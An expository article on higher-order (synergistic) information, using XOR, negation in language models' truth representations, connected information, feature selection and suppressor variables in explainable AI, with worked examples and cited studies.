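# Higher-Order Information in Neural Representations: When the Answer Depends on Feature Combinations but on No Single Feature

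## Independence, information and the exclusive-or example

Higher-order information is what several variables together reveal about a quantity but none of them reveals alone. The idea comes from information theory and statistics. It matters for artificial neural networks because much research on what a trained network computes tests one property of the input at a time, such as the presence of a certain word. Researchers check whether the property predicts the answer, or whether some pattern of activity inside the network tracks the property. For some tasks, this check finds nothing for any single property, even though two of the properties together determine the answer. The smallest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two coin flips, which is 1 when exactly one of the flips is 1, and negation in English is a natural example.

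### Terms and formulas

Let s be an input, such as a sentence, drawn at random from some collection. A *feature* is either a variable x = g(s) that describes the input ("the sentence contains the word *not*") or a property that can be read from a network's internal activity. The *target* y is the correct answer to the task, treated as a random variable. A *representation* is the vector of activations r = f(s) at a given place in a network. For example, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) studied the language model LLaMA3-8B and represented each sentence by the 4,096 activations at the model's twelfth layer for the sentence's last token (word or punctuation mark).

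Two variables are *independent* if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for every pair of values.

Whether two features are independent depends on the collection of inputs, so features that are independent in one mix of sentences may be dependent in another.

The remaining definitions measure uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of y is

H(y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1 / p(y)),

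with the sum running over the values of y. It is the average uncertainty about y before one has seen anything else: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a coin that always lands the same way, about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. *Conditional entropy*, H(y | x), is the uncertainty about y that remains on average once x is known. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

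I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

In words, it is the average reduction in uncertainty about y from learning x. Mutual information is never negative, it has the same value in both directions, and it is zero exactly when x and y are independent. An equivalent formula, which Griffith (2014) uses in *Quantifying Synergistic Information*, makes the last property easy to see:

I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

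Under independence every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0.

*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable z:

I(x; y | z) = H(y | z) − H(y | x, z).

A chain rule ties these quantities together. What x and z jointly reveal about y is what z reveals, plus what x adds for someone who knows z:

I(x, z; y) = I(z; y) + I(x; y | z).

### Two fair bits

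Toss two fair coins, a and b, and let y be their XOR. Four rows, each with probability 1/4, describe everything that can happen.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the four rows have y = 1, so H(y) is 1 bit. Suppose someone learns that a = 0. The first two rows remain, and y is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Learning that a = 1 leaves the last two rows, again one of each. Either way the uncertainty about y is still a full bit, so

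I(a; y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The columns for a and b play the same part, so I(b; y) = 0 as well. With both coins known, a single row remains and nothing about y is uncertain:

I(a, b; y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now take someone who knows b and is about to learn a. If b = 0, then y equals a; if b = 1, then y is the opposite of a. In both cases a removes the whole of the remaining uncertainty, and

I(a; y | b) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

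The chain rule confirms the sum: 0 bits from b, plus 1 bit from a given b, makes 1 bit.

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, uses this table to show that conditioning can increase mutual information, although it never increases entropy on average. Here, conditioning on a third variable raises the mutual information from zero to one bit, the maximum for a binary variable. An observer who already knows one coin flip can determine the exclusive-or from the other flip, which alone gives no information about it.

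The table is also symmetric. Just as y is the XOR of a and b, a is the XOR of b and y, and b is the XOR of a and y. All three pairs are independent. Medina-Mardones, Rosas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* that the mutual information of every pair is therefore zero, just as it would be for three unrelated coins. They call XOR perhaps the simplest example of a high-order dependence. Griffith calls it the canonical example of synergy, meaning information about a target that sources give together but none gives alone. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, extends the pattern to any number of bits.

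Most functions of two bits are less extreme than XOR. For example, y = a AND b is 1 only when both coins are 1. If a = 0, y must be 0, so a alone provides information about y: I(a; y) ≈ 0.31 bits, out of the 0.81 bits that both coins provide together. A researcher who examined only a would notice that it mattered. Of the sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of two fair bits, only XOR and its complement (1 when the bits agree) depend on both bits but are statistically independent of each one alone. XOR is therefore a special case, and one could fairly object that it doesn't occur outside textbooks.

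### Negation as a natural case

An example using the word *not* answers part of that objection. For each of four sentences about one city, c is 1 if the claim without *not* is true, n is 1 if the sentence contains *not*, and y is 1 if the sentence as written is true.

| Sentence | c | n | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Oslo is in Norway. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The city of Oslo is in Venezuela. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
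| The city of Oslo is not in Norway. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is the XOR table, apart from the order of the rows. The truth of the underlying claim and the presence of *not* together determine whether the sentence is true, but when the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the sentence's truth is independent of each feature on its own.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such a collection in *The Geometry of Truth*, using world cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. They wrote one true and one false statement about each city's location, then made a second set by inserting *not* into every statement. Together, the two sets contain four sentences per city, one for each combination of true or false and with or without *not*. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer, so that a sentence ending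 in "China" would not be true more often than the rest.

I(c; y) is zero only when half the sentences contain *not*. If only one in ten did, and half of the underlying claims were still true, a reader who ignored negation and reported c would be right 90% of the time, and I(c; y) would be about 0.53 bits. I(n; y) would still be zero because c would still be balanced. Ordinary text is not balanced in this way, so researchers usually build exact independence into a test set. Otherwise, a network that had learned only to report c would look competent.

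Language models show something close to that shortcut. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of each statement with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, because the model still ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Text probability largely follows c, which matches the truth for affirmative statements and is its opposite for negated ones.

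Bürger and colleagues write the same structure with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. They give each statement a truth label τ and a polarity p, which is +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. In this notation XOR becomes multiplication. The truth of a sentence is the truth of the un-negated claim times the polarity. This makes it easy to see why no weighted sum of claim and polarity can equal their product.

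The choice of c and n as "the" features is partly arbitrary. The value of c is not a word in the sentence; a reader has to work it out by combining "Oslo" with "Venezuela" and using knowledge of geography. Since XOR is symmetric, someone who took truth and negation as the basic features would describe c as their combination. A commenter on the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* made a similar point, suggesting that a language model may treat truth as a basic feature even where, logically, it is an XOR of others. Another suggestion in the same discussion is that XORing a feature with an indicator for *not* may be exactly the computation that captures the effect of the word. Both are conjectures, but they illustrate that "no single feature predicts the answer" is always relative to a list of features. A network that does the task well must at some point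 represent the answer itself, and at that point a single feature does predict it.

### Association, use and readability

Three questions about a feature are easy to run together.

*Is the feature associated with the target in the data?* This question is about the inputs and their labels, so we can answer it by computing I(x; y), without a network. For *not* in the balanced city statements, the answer is no.

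A model uses a feature if changing that feature, while keeping everything else the same, would change the model's output. A lack of association in the data doesn't settle whether the model uses the feature. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two prompts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each separately favour "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" favours no particular animal, because it can attach to any concept, but a model that ignored it would give the wrong answer.

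Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.1, on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two candidate answers. The correct answer scored higher in 92% to 97% of cases on the affirmative prompts, but in only 45% to 58% on the negated prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation still shifted the odds towards the answer it makes correct in 95% to 98% of pairs, although often too little to change which answer scored higher. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models ignore *not*. The word influences the output, but other parts of the network outweigh it. When the researchers disabled the attention modules (the parts that move information between words) from a middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69% at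 the best choice of layer.

The shift in odds is limited evidence that these models combine *not* with the concept it negates, because a general loss of confidence after *not* would shift the odds the same way. Zhou and colleagues found better evidence by tracing the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found that attention carries information about *not* to the position of the negated word, and that middle layers pass on a vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid".

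A feature may be readable from the model's activations, the representation r, whether or not it is associated with the target. Bürger and colleagues approximate a statement's activation vector as an average for its topic, plus τ times one direction, plus τp times another. The first direction tracks truth. The multiplier of the second, τp, is the truth of the un-negated claim, which is independent of τ in a balanced set. Both τ and τp can therefore be read from the same vector. Along the truth direction, a randomly chosen true statement scored above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

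Being able to read a property from a representation also does not show that the model uses it. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a representation. Marks and Tegmark compared two ways of fitting one for truth and found very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false statements of that kind. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. Despite the probes' similar accuracy, after training on the affirmative city statements, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13, while the direction from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.77.

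Testing whether a model uses a combination of features may require altering more than one feature at a time. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) examines how language models decide whether one sentence follows from another when either may contain a negation. It proposes that the models check whether the two sentences describe the same event and, only if they do, whether their polarities agree. Intervening on both internal features at once produced the predicted answers more reliably than intervening on either alone, though the evidence comes from a controlled grammar of simple English sentences.

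The main interpretation methods differ in which of these questions they address. Input attribution divides credit for an output among the input features, and interventions alter internal activity to see what the output depends on. Both concern what the network uses. Linear probes test readability. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, produce candidate features that nobody specified in advance. Information decomposition splits mutual information into the parts that sources give singly, redundantly or only together, and it can be applied to data or activations. Zhou and colleagues note that many earlier studies of network internals dealt with predictions that can be explained by adding up separate pieces of evidence. Negation and XOR cannot be explained this way. The question is which of these methods can find the features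 behind an answer that no single feature predicts, and which can also explain how the network combines them.

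## How dependence on combinations differs from dependence between pairs

Any two of the three variables in the XOR table are independent, yet any two determine the third. A standard example from probability theory has the same structure. A tetrahedron has one red face, one green face, one blue face and a fourth face with all three colours. When it is rolled, each colour has probability 1/2 of being on the face it lands on. Any two colours appear together only on the fourth face, which has probability 1/4, or 1/2 × 1/2, so they are independent. All three colours also appear together with probability 1/4, but if they were mutually independent, that probability would be 1/8. Red appears exactly when green and blue are both present or both absent, so it is the complement of their XOR.

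*On a probabilistic Bernstein model* (Rubinshtein and Sherstyukov, 2021) credits the example to the mathematician S. N. Bernstein. Events are *mutually independent* if, for every group of them, the probability that the whole group occurs is the product of the separate probabilities. *Pairwise* independence requires this only for groups of two. According to Krengel (2011), in *On the Contributions of Georg Bohlmann to Probability Theory*, Bohlmann (1869–1928) appears to have been the first to formally define mutual independence for n events.

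Sets of more than three events can also be pairwise independent without being mutually independent. Kopanov (2024), in *Examples of Events That Are Pairwise Independent but Not Mutually Independent*, uses a die with 2^(N−1) faces and N colours to construct N events that are dependent together, although every smaller group is mutually independent. Checking all pairs, or even all groups of ten, therefore can't rule out dependence among eleven variables.

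### Connected information

The total dependence among several variables is easy to measure. The *multi-information* is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of all the variables together:

I(x₁; …; x_N) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(x₁, …, x_N).

For XOR, the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if a and b were copies of one coin and y were an unrelated coin, but then all the dependence would be between a and b. In *Network information and connected correlations*, Schneidman, Still and colleagues (2003) separate such cases by measuring how much of the dependence an observer could infer from small groups of variables.

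Suppose the observer knows how every pair of variables is distributed and nothing else. Many joint distributions may fit that knowledge. The one with the highest entropy is the one that adds no structure beyond what the pairs require. Write H₂ for its entropy and, in general, H_k for the highest entropy that is compatible with the distributions of all groups of k variables. The *connected information* of order k is the drop in entropy on moving from groups of k − 1 to groups of k:

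I_C(k) = H_{k−1} − H_k.

It is never negative, and the terms from k = 2 to k = N add up to the multi-information.

For XOR, each variable alone is distributed like a fair coin, so H₁ = 3 bits. Each pair is distributed like two independent fair coins, so a model of three independent coins still matches all the pairwise distributions, and H₂ = 3 bits. The real distribution has four equally likely rows, so H₃ = 2 bits. The second-order term is therefore 3 − 3 = 0 bits, and the third-order term is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

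AND gives the opposite result. H₁ is 1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81 bits, because y is 1 only a quarter of the time. The distributions of (a, y) and (b, y) show that y is never 1 when either input is 0, so the row where a, b and y are all 1 must have probability 1/4. The distribution of (a, b) gives a = b = 1 a total probability of 1/4, so y can't be 0 there. The pairwise distributions therefore determine the probability of every row, and H₂ equals the true value of 2 bits. The second-order term is 0.81 bits and the third-order term is zero.

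AND has no higher-order dependence in the sense of connected information, even though it needs both inputs. Switching an input on never makes y = 1 less likely, whatever the other input is, and y is 1 exactly when a + b exceeds 1.5. In XOR, the value of b determines whether switching a on raises or lowers y. Higher-order dependence in this sense is therefore a narrower notion than "the answer needs several features".

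Schneidman and colleagues found that some kinds of noise give AND a third-order component, and that noise can also give XOR a second-order one. For example, if the output of XOR flips a fifth of the time when both inputs are 1 and never otherwise, then y is 1 with probability 0.6 when a = 1 and 0.5 when a = 0, so a alone is weakly informative about y. They also showed that when a hidden variable switches the pairwise relation among three others, those three can display a third-order dependence that none of the underlying rules contains.

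Connected information gives one total per order and doesn't identify the variables responsible. Margolin, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Multivariate dependence and genetic networks inference*, assign it to particular groups. To test a group, they find the highest entropy compatible with every distribution that doesn't involve the whole group at once, then add the group's own distribution and measure how far the entropy drops. Their motivating case is a gene controlled by two proteins. Pairwise terms are enough if the proteins' contributions to the gene's activity add, but the model needs a third-order term if they multiply. If the two proteins also depend on each other, a network diagram with a line between every two interacting variables shows the same triangle in both cases.

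### Interaction information

An older measure uses only ordinary mutual information. The *interaction information* of three variables, in the sign convention of Schneidman and colleagues, compares what two sources reveal separately with what they reveal together:

I₃ = I(a; y) + I(b; y) − I(a, b; y).

By the chain rule, this equals I(a; y) − I(a; y | b). A negative value means synergy, where a and b together provide more information about y than the sum of what each provides alone. A positive value means redundancy. Some authors define the quantity with the opposite sign, and others call it co-information, so readers need the formula to interpret the sign of a published value.

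| Relation | Second-order connected information | Third-order connected information | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a XOR b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| y = a AND b | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Three copies of one coin | 2 | 0 | +1 |

The values are in bits. Interaction information is the difference between synergy and redundancy, so it can be zero when both are present. It doesn't measure third-order dependence, because it is nonzero for AND and for the three copies even though pairwise dependence fully accounts for both.

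### Expanding a function by order

Connected information describes a distribution. One can also sort the function that produces the answer into orders. Let α = +1 when a = 1 and α = −1 when a = 0, and define β from b in the same way. Every function of the two bits is then a unique sum of a constant, a multiple of α, a multiple of β and a multiple of the product αβ:

XOR = (1 − αβ)/2

AND = (1 + α + β + αβ)/4

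AND has terms of every order, while XOR's only non-constant term is the product. When the bits are fair and independent, the coefficient of α is half the difference between P(y = 1 | a = 1) and P(y = 1 | a = 0). For AND, this is half of 1/2 − 0, which gives the 1/4 in the formula. For XOR, it is zero, which is equivalent to I(a; y) = 0.

For AND, the single-feature terms of the expansion account for two thirds of the variance of y and the product for the remaining third, while for XOR the product accounts for all of it. AND can contain a product and still have no third-order connected information because its output can be recovered without the product. The remaining terms, (1 + α + β)/4, equal 3/4 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1/4 otherwise, so a cut-off at 1/2 still gives the right answer in every row. XOR without its product is the constant 1/2, so no cut-off can separate its rows.

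These coefficients depend on the coding. With bits written as 0 and 1, XOR = a + b − 2ab, so a seems to have an effect of its own. But its coefficient of 1 is the effect of changing a from 0 to 1 when b is 0. When b is 1, the effect is −1. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two effects average to zero.

### Parity, and what happens when the bits are not fair

Parity has the same form for any number of bits. If α₁ to α_n are the n bits in plus/minus-one form, then

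parity = (1 − (−1)ⁿ α₁α₂…α_n)/2,

which is a constant and a single product of all n variables. Someone who knows n − 1 of the bits still lacks one fair coin, and that coin alone decides whether the count of 1s is odd or even. Every set of n − 1 bits is therefore independent of the target. Together with the target there are n + 1 variables, and all the connected information, one bit, is of order n + 1. Nothing at a lower order hints at which bits belong in the parity, which makes a search for them expensive.

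The independence in these examples depends on the coins being fair. Let a and b still be independent of each other, but let each be 1 with probability 0.6. If a = 1, then y is 1 only when b = 0, which has probability 0.4. If a = 0, the probability that y = 1 is 0.6. Overall y is 1 with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so

I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a) = 0.999 − 0.971 ≈ 0.028 bits.

Someone who sees only a and guesses that y is its opposite is right 60% of the time. This association is small, at 0.028 bits, but a standard significance test on about 200 examples would detect it roughly 80% of the time. If the probability is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the association falls to about 0.0003 bits, and the same test would need around 20,000 examples to detect it as often. At 0.7, the association rises to 0.10 bits.

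The expansion shows where the association comes from. Let μ be the average of α and of β, which is 0.2 when each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and write α = μ + α′ and β = μ + β′, so that α′ and β′ average zero. Then

αβ = μ² + μα′ + μβ′ + α′β′.

The product now contains single-feature terms of size μ. They account for about 8% of the variance of y, although the function hasn't changed. So the function and the distribution of inputs together determine the order of a dependence, as they did for the city statements.

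When bits are biased, a parity of many bits depends much less on any single bit than the XOR of two bits does. If each of n bits is independently 1 with probability 0.6, switching one bit changes the probability that the parity is 1 by 0.2 to the power n − 1. That is 0.2 for two bits, 0.04 for three and about 0.0000005 for ten. The XOR of two natural features is rarely exactly independent of either feature, but a single bit's association with a ten-bit parity is too small to detect in any realistic sample, even with biased bits.

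### Two distributions that standard measures cannot separate

So far, the mutual information I(a, b; y) has been enough to distinguish XOR from unrelated coins. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) constructs a harder case. It uses three variables, X, Y and Z, each with four possible values that encode two bits. X consists of the bits X₀ and X₁, and Y and Z are split the same way.

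In the *dyadic* distribution, every rule links two variables: X₀ = Y₁, Y₀ = Z₁ and Z₀ = X₁. In the *triadic* distribution, each of X₀, Y₀ and Z₀ is the XOR of the other two, while X₁, Y₁ and Z₁ are copies of a single coin flip. Both distributions have eight equally likely outcomes.

| Quantity (bits) | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy | 3 | 3 |
| Information X gives about Y | 1 | 1 |
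| Information X gives about Y when Z is known | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction information | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order connected information | 3 | 2 |
| Third-order connected information | 0 | 1 |

In the dyadic case, X and Y share one bit that is independent of Z. In the triadic case, they share the copied bit, which adds no information once Z is known because Z also contains it. But once Z is known, X₀ determines Y₀ through the XOR, so X and Y share a different bit. The totals are therefore the same in both cases, but for different reasons. The interaction information of the triadic distribution is zero because one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy.

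Every entropy and every mutual information, conditional or not, is the same for the two distributions, so no sum or difference of these quantities can distinguish them. James and Crutchfield tried more than two dozen measures and found five that could, including connected information and partial information decomposition. They also ran standard algorithms for learning a network of dependencies from data, and for both distributions every algorithm returned three variables with no links between them.

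Splitting each variable into its two bits would make the rules obvious, but a researcher may not know the right split. James and Crutchfield imagine three probes in a cluster of neurons, each touching two neurons and reporting a single number from 0 to 3. They also show how to make the XOR harder to detect by replacing each of its three bits with the parity of two new ones. The six new bits are dependent as a group, but any five of them look like independent coin flips.

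*Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) connects *model-free interactions* to information theory, and these interactions do distinguish the two distributions. They depend on the probabilities of particular outcomes, whereas entropy is an average over all outcomes. For binary variables, the interaction between a and b is the change in the log-odds of a when b goes from 0 to 1, with every other variable held at 0. The three-way interaction is the change in that quantity when a third variable goes from 0 to 1. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, Jansma gives every forbidden outcome the same small probability ε and every allowed outcome the same larger probability p.

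For four-valued variables, the same calculation uses two chosen values of each variable. Between the values 0 and 3, the three-way interaction is log(pε³/pε³) = 0 for the dyadic distribution and log(ε⁴/pε³) = log(ε/p), a large negative number, for the triadic one. The sum over all choices of values is also zero for the dyadic distribution and strongly negative for the triadic one.

Applying this definition to a neural network raises some problems. The definition covers only binary and categorical variables, whereas activations are continuous. It requires counting cases in which all the other variables are 0, which are rare when there are many variables. The results also depend on the choice of 0 as the reference value. For XOR, Jansma obtains nonzero pairwise interactions even though every pair is independent, because a and b always agree when y is held at 0.

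Whether a relation such as AND counts as higher-order still depends on the measure. Its third-order connected information is zero, but its three-way model-free interaction is half the size of XOR's at the same noise level. In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) measure synergy as the distance between the true distribution and the closest blend of two models, each of which lets only one source inform the target. This gives about 0.27 bits for AND. They considered defining synergy by removing only the three-way term, as connected information does, but rejected this because it doesn't divide mutual information into parts that add up. For the XOR of two fair bits, connected information and their formula both give one bit.

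### When pairwise models are enough

Maximum-entropy models that use only pairs have fitted recordings of neurons, natural images and the velocities of birds in flocks well, though one would expect them to fail often if higher-order rules are common. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, show that such models can fit well even when every underlying rule is higher-order.

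Their simplest example is a chain of XORs. It starts with two fair coins, x₁ and x₂, and their XOR, x₃. No pairwise model captures the relation among these three variables. The next variable, x₄, is the XOR of x₂ and x₃. Because x₃ already contains x₂, the two copies cancel and x₄ equals x₁, which is a relation between a pair. The variable after that, x₅, is the XOR of x₂ and x₄, so it equals x₃. A pairwise model therefore reproduces two of the three XOR rules exactly. As the chain grows to N variables in this way, the pairwise model misses one of the N − 2 rules.

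Merchan and Nemenman then simulated about 800 networks with random three-way couplings and over 4,000 with random four-way couplings, each with at most 22 binary variables. They fitted a pairwise model to each network and measured the model's error in bits per variable. The error almost never exceeded 0.3 and was greatest, at about 0.25 to 0.3, when the entropy per variable was between 0.5 and 0.6 bits. When the entropy was 0.25 bits, the error fell to about 0.07 for three-way couplings and 0.04 for four-way couplings.

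Merchan and Nemenman describe the fit as quite good even in some of the worst cases, which seems generous. In the networks with four-way couplings, a model with no dependence has an error of 1 minus the entropy per variable. Near the peak, that error is only 0.4 to 0.5, so the pairwise model leaves at least half of the dependence unexplained. At an entropy of 0.25, the pairwise model's error is 0.04, compared with 0.75 for the model with no dependence, so it captures nearly all of the dependence there.

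The good fits came from networks whose rules were dense and strong enough to leave few likely states. Their variables formed clusters that rose and fell together, as x₁ and x₄ do in the chain, and pairwise links are enough to describe a cluster. Merchan and Nemenman don't claim to have explained the biological data. The salamander retinal neurons in the original recordings fired rarely and had weaker correlations than the simulated variables. Pairwise models also fitted less well when researchers recorded from more neurons.

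Given their result, a good pairwise fit is weak evidence that the underlying rules are pairwise. How often pairwise models suffice depends on how much the rules overlap, and two fair features and their XOR have no such overlap. An average error can also hide a model's failure on the one relation that matters for a task. In a chain of 102 variables, the pairwise model reproduces 99 of the 100 rules but predicts x₃ from x₁ and x₂ correctly only half the time.

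## Why a feature independent of the answer can still be needed

Researchers with many candidate features often first measure how strongly each one is associated with the target and drop those that show no association. If the target is the XOR of two fair bits, this procedure drops both bits, even though together they determine the target. Zero mutual information, I(x; y) = 0, means only that x alone doesn't help predict y, and x may still help when combined with other features.

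### When a feature can be dropped

If I(x; y) = 0, feature x tells us nothing about the answer y on its own, but it may still add information when combined with other features. x adds nothing to a set S of other features when I(x; y | S) = 0. We can safely discard x, whichever other features we keep, only if this holds for every S, from the empty set to the set of all the other features.

Conditioning only on small sets of other features can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. If y is the parity of three independent fair bits a, b and c, then I(a; y), I(a; y | b) and I(a; y | c) are all zero, but I(a; y | b, c) is 1 bit. Conditioning only on the largest set can cause the same error. Suppose y = a XOR b and the data also contain a′, a copy of a. Then I(a; y | b, a′) = 0 because a adds nothing once a′ is known, and the reverse is also true. A researcher who dropped both would be left with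 b, which predicts nothing about y on its own. Checking every set is rarely practical, since 20 other features form about a million sets.

Philosophers have studied the same problem in terms of evidence. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called evidence relevant to a hypothesis if it changes the hypothesis's probability. He showed that knowing whether two pieces of evidence are each relevant does not settle whether they are relevant together, and Wesley Salmon developed the point in "Confirmation and Relevance" (1975). XOR is an extreme case, since learning only that a = 1 or only that b = 1 leaves the probability of y = 1 unchanged, but learning both reduces it to zero.

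In machine learning, this question arises in feature selection, the choice of which variables to give a model. In *Wrappers for Feature Subset Selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) call a feature *strongly relevant* if it adds information even when all the other features are known. It is *weakly relevant* if it adds none when all the others are known but adds some when only a subset of them is known, and *irrelevant* if it never adds any. They illustrate this with five binary features, where x₄ is the opposite of x₂, x₅ is the opposite of x₃, and the target is x₁ XOR x₂. All eight possible inputs are equally likely.

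| Feature | Information alone (bits) | Given all the others | Given the most favourable set | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | strongly relevant |
| x₂, x₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | weakly relevant |
| x₃, x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

One of the five features is necessary, two can replace each other, and two are irrelevant, but all five look the same when examined one at a time. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) makes the general point that two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together.

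Relevance in this sense concerns the best possible predictor. A particular model may be unable to benefit from a relevant feature. For example, a weighted sum with a cut-off cannot benefit from either input of an XOR.

### Faithfulness in causal discovery

Causal discovery tries to recover a graph from data, with arrows showing which variables directly influence which. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) sets out the standard rules for reading independence off such a graph. A *collider* is a variable where two arrows of a path meet head to head. It blocks the path unless one conditions on the collider or on something it influences. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. The graph is *faithful* if every independence in the data comes from blocked paths.

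XOR violates faithfulness because, with fair bits, a and y are independent even though an arrow connects them in the graph a → y ← b. Many discovery algorithms start with every pair of variables linked and delete a link whenever they find the pair independent. On XOR data, such an algorithm deletes all three links and returns the same empty graph it would for three unrelated coins. This is also why every algorithm James and Crutchfield tried returned an empty network.

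The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation needs a coincidence. If a and b are each 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, neither is independent of y, and the graph is faithful again. (Biasing only one of them is not enough, because y then stays independent of the biased bit.) But each association with y is then only about 0.0003 bits, so with far fewer than 20,000 examples the algorithm will usually make the same mistake. Researchers also create the coincidence deliberately when they balance a test set.

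### Suppressor variables

A feature that is independent of the target can also help by removing noise from another feature. Such a feature is a *suppressor variable*. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate intake + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Breakfast has nothing to do with whether the patient is diabetic. But a glucose reading of 130 suggests diabetes if the patient ate no carbohydrate, since the expected readings are 85 for a healthy patient and 125 for a diabetic one. After an intake of 100 the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the same result suggests good health. Glucose is a collider here, because both breakfast and diabetes influence it. Once a doctor knows the glucose reading, breakfast becomes informative about diabetes.

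Statisticians have written about suppressors since the 1940s, but their definitions partly contradict one another. Suppressors have become important in explainable AI (XAI), which builds tools to explain a model's predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues from two small examples that the most popular XAI tools mislead users by giving suppressors high importance.

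In Example B, x₁ = y − x₂, and x₂ is independent of y. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1 and recovers y exactly, although x₂ alone carries no information about y.

In Example A, the target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ is y plus Gaussian noise, and x₂ is only noise, but the two noises are correlated. The best linear model uses x₂ to predict part of the noise in x₁ and subtracts it. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weight on x₂ is −1.01 times the weight on x₁. The model is right 97% of the time, compared with 87% using x₁ alone. With other variances, the weight on x₂ can be more than twice the weight on x₁ in magnitude, and a reader could easily conclude that x₂ matters twice as much.

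### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method for scoring features should give a feature nonzero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the *statistical association property*. A method can have this property and still ignore an associated feature. They describe the property as "necessary, though not sufficient" for checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and finding things to intervene on.

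People can misread a high importance score for a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model correct another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age is important may conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or may distrust a sound model because its explanation highlights a feature known to be unrelated to the disease. In hiring, a high score for sex could mean that the model uses sex to judge candidates, or that it removes the influence of sex from another variable. The score can also mislead someone looking for ways to change an outcome, because altering a suppressor can change the prediction without affecting the outcome.

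Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested how often methods make this error. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined a pattern on the left side of each image. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered the upper right corner and the upper left, where it overlapped the first pattern. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each method ranked the class-related pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME, which fits a linear approximation around one input, scored only about 0.6. Methods that shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy scored about the same. Methods based on the covariance between each feature and the model's output scored close to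 1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the exact scores for Example A in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Gradients, LIME, shuffling and several other popular methods give x₂ nonzero importance, but the covariance method gives it zero because the best model has cancelled the noise that x₂ shares with x₁.

So these methods do highlight features with no association with the answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. Wilming, Budding and colleagues believe people assume an association when told that a feature is important, but their experiments tested methods, not readers. There is also a good reason to list suppressors. In Example A, if the two noises stopped being correlated after the model went into use, its accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%, below what x₁ achieves alone. Someone responsible for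 the model would need to know that it relies on x₂, which an explanation with the statistical association property would leave out.

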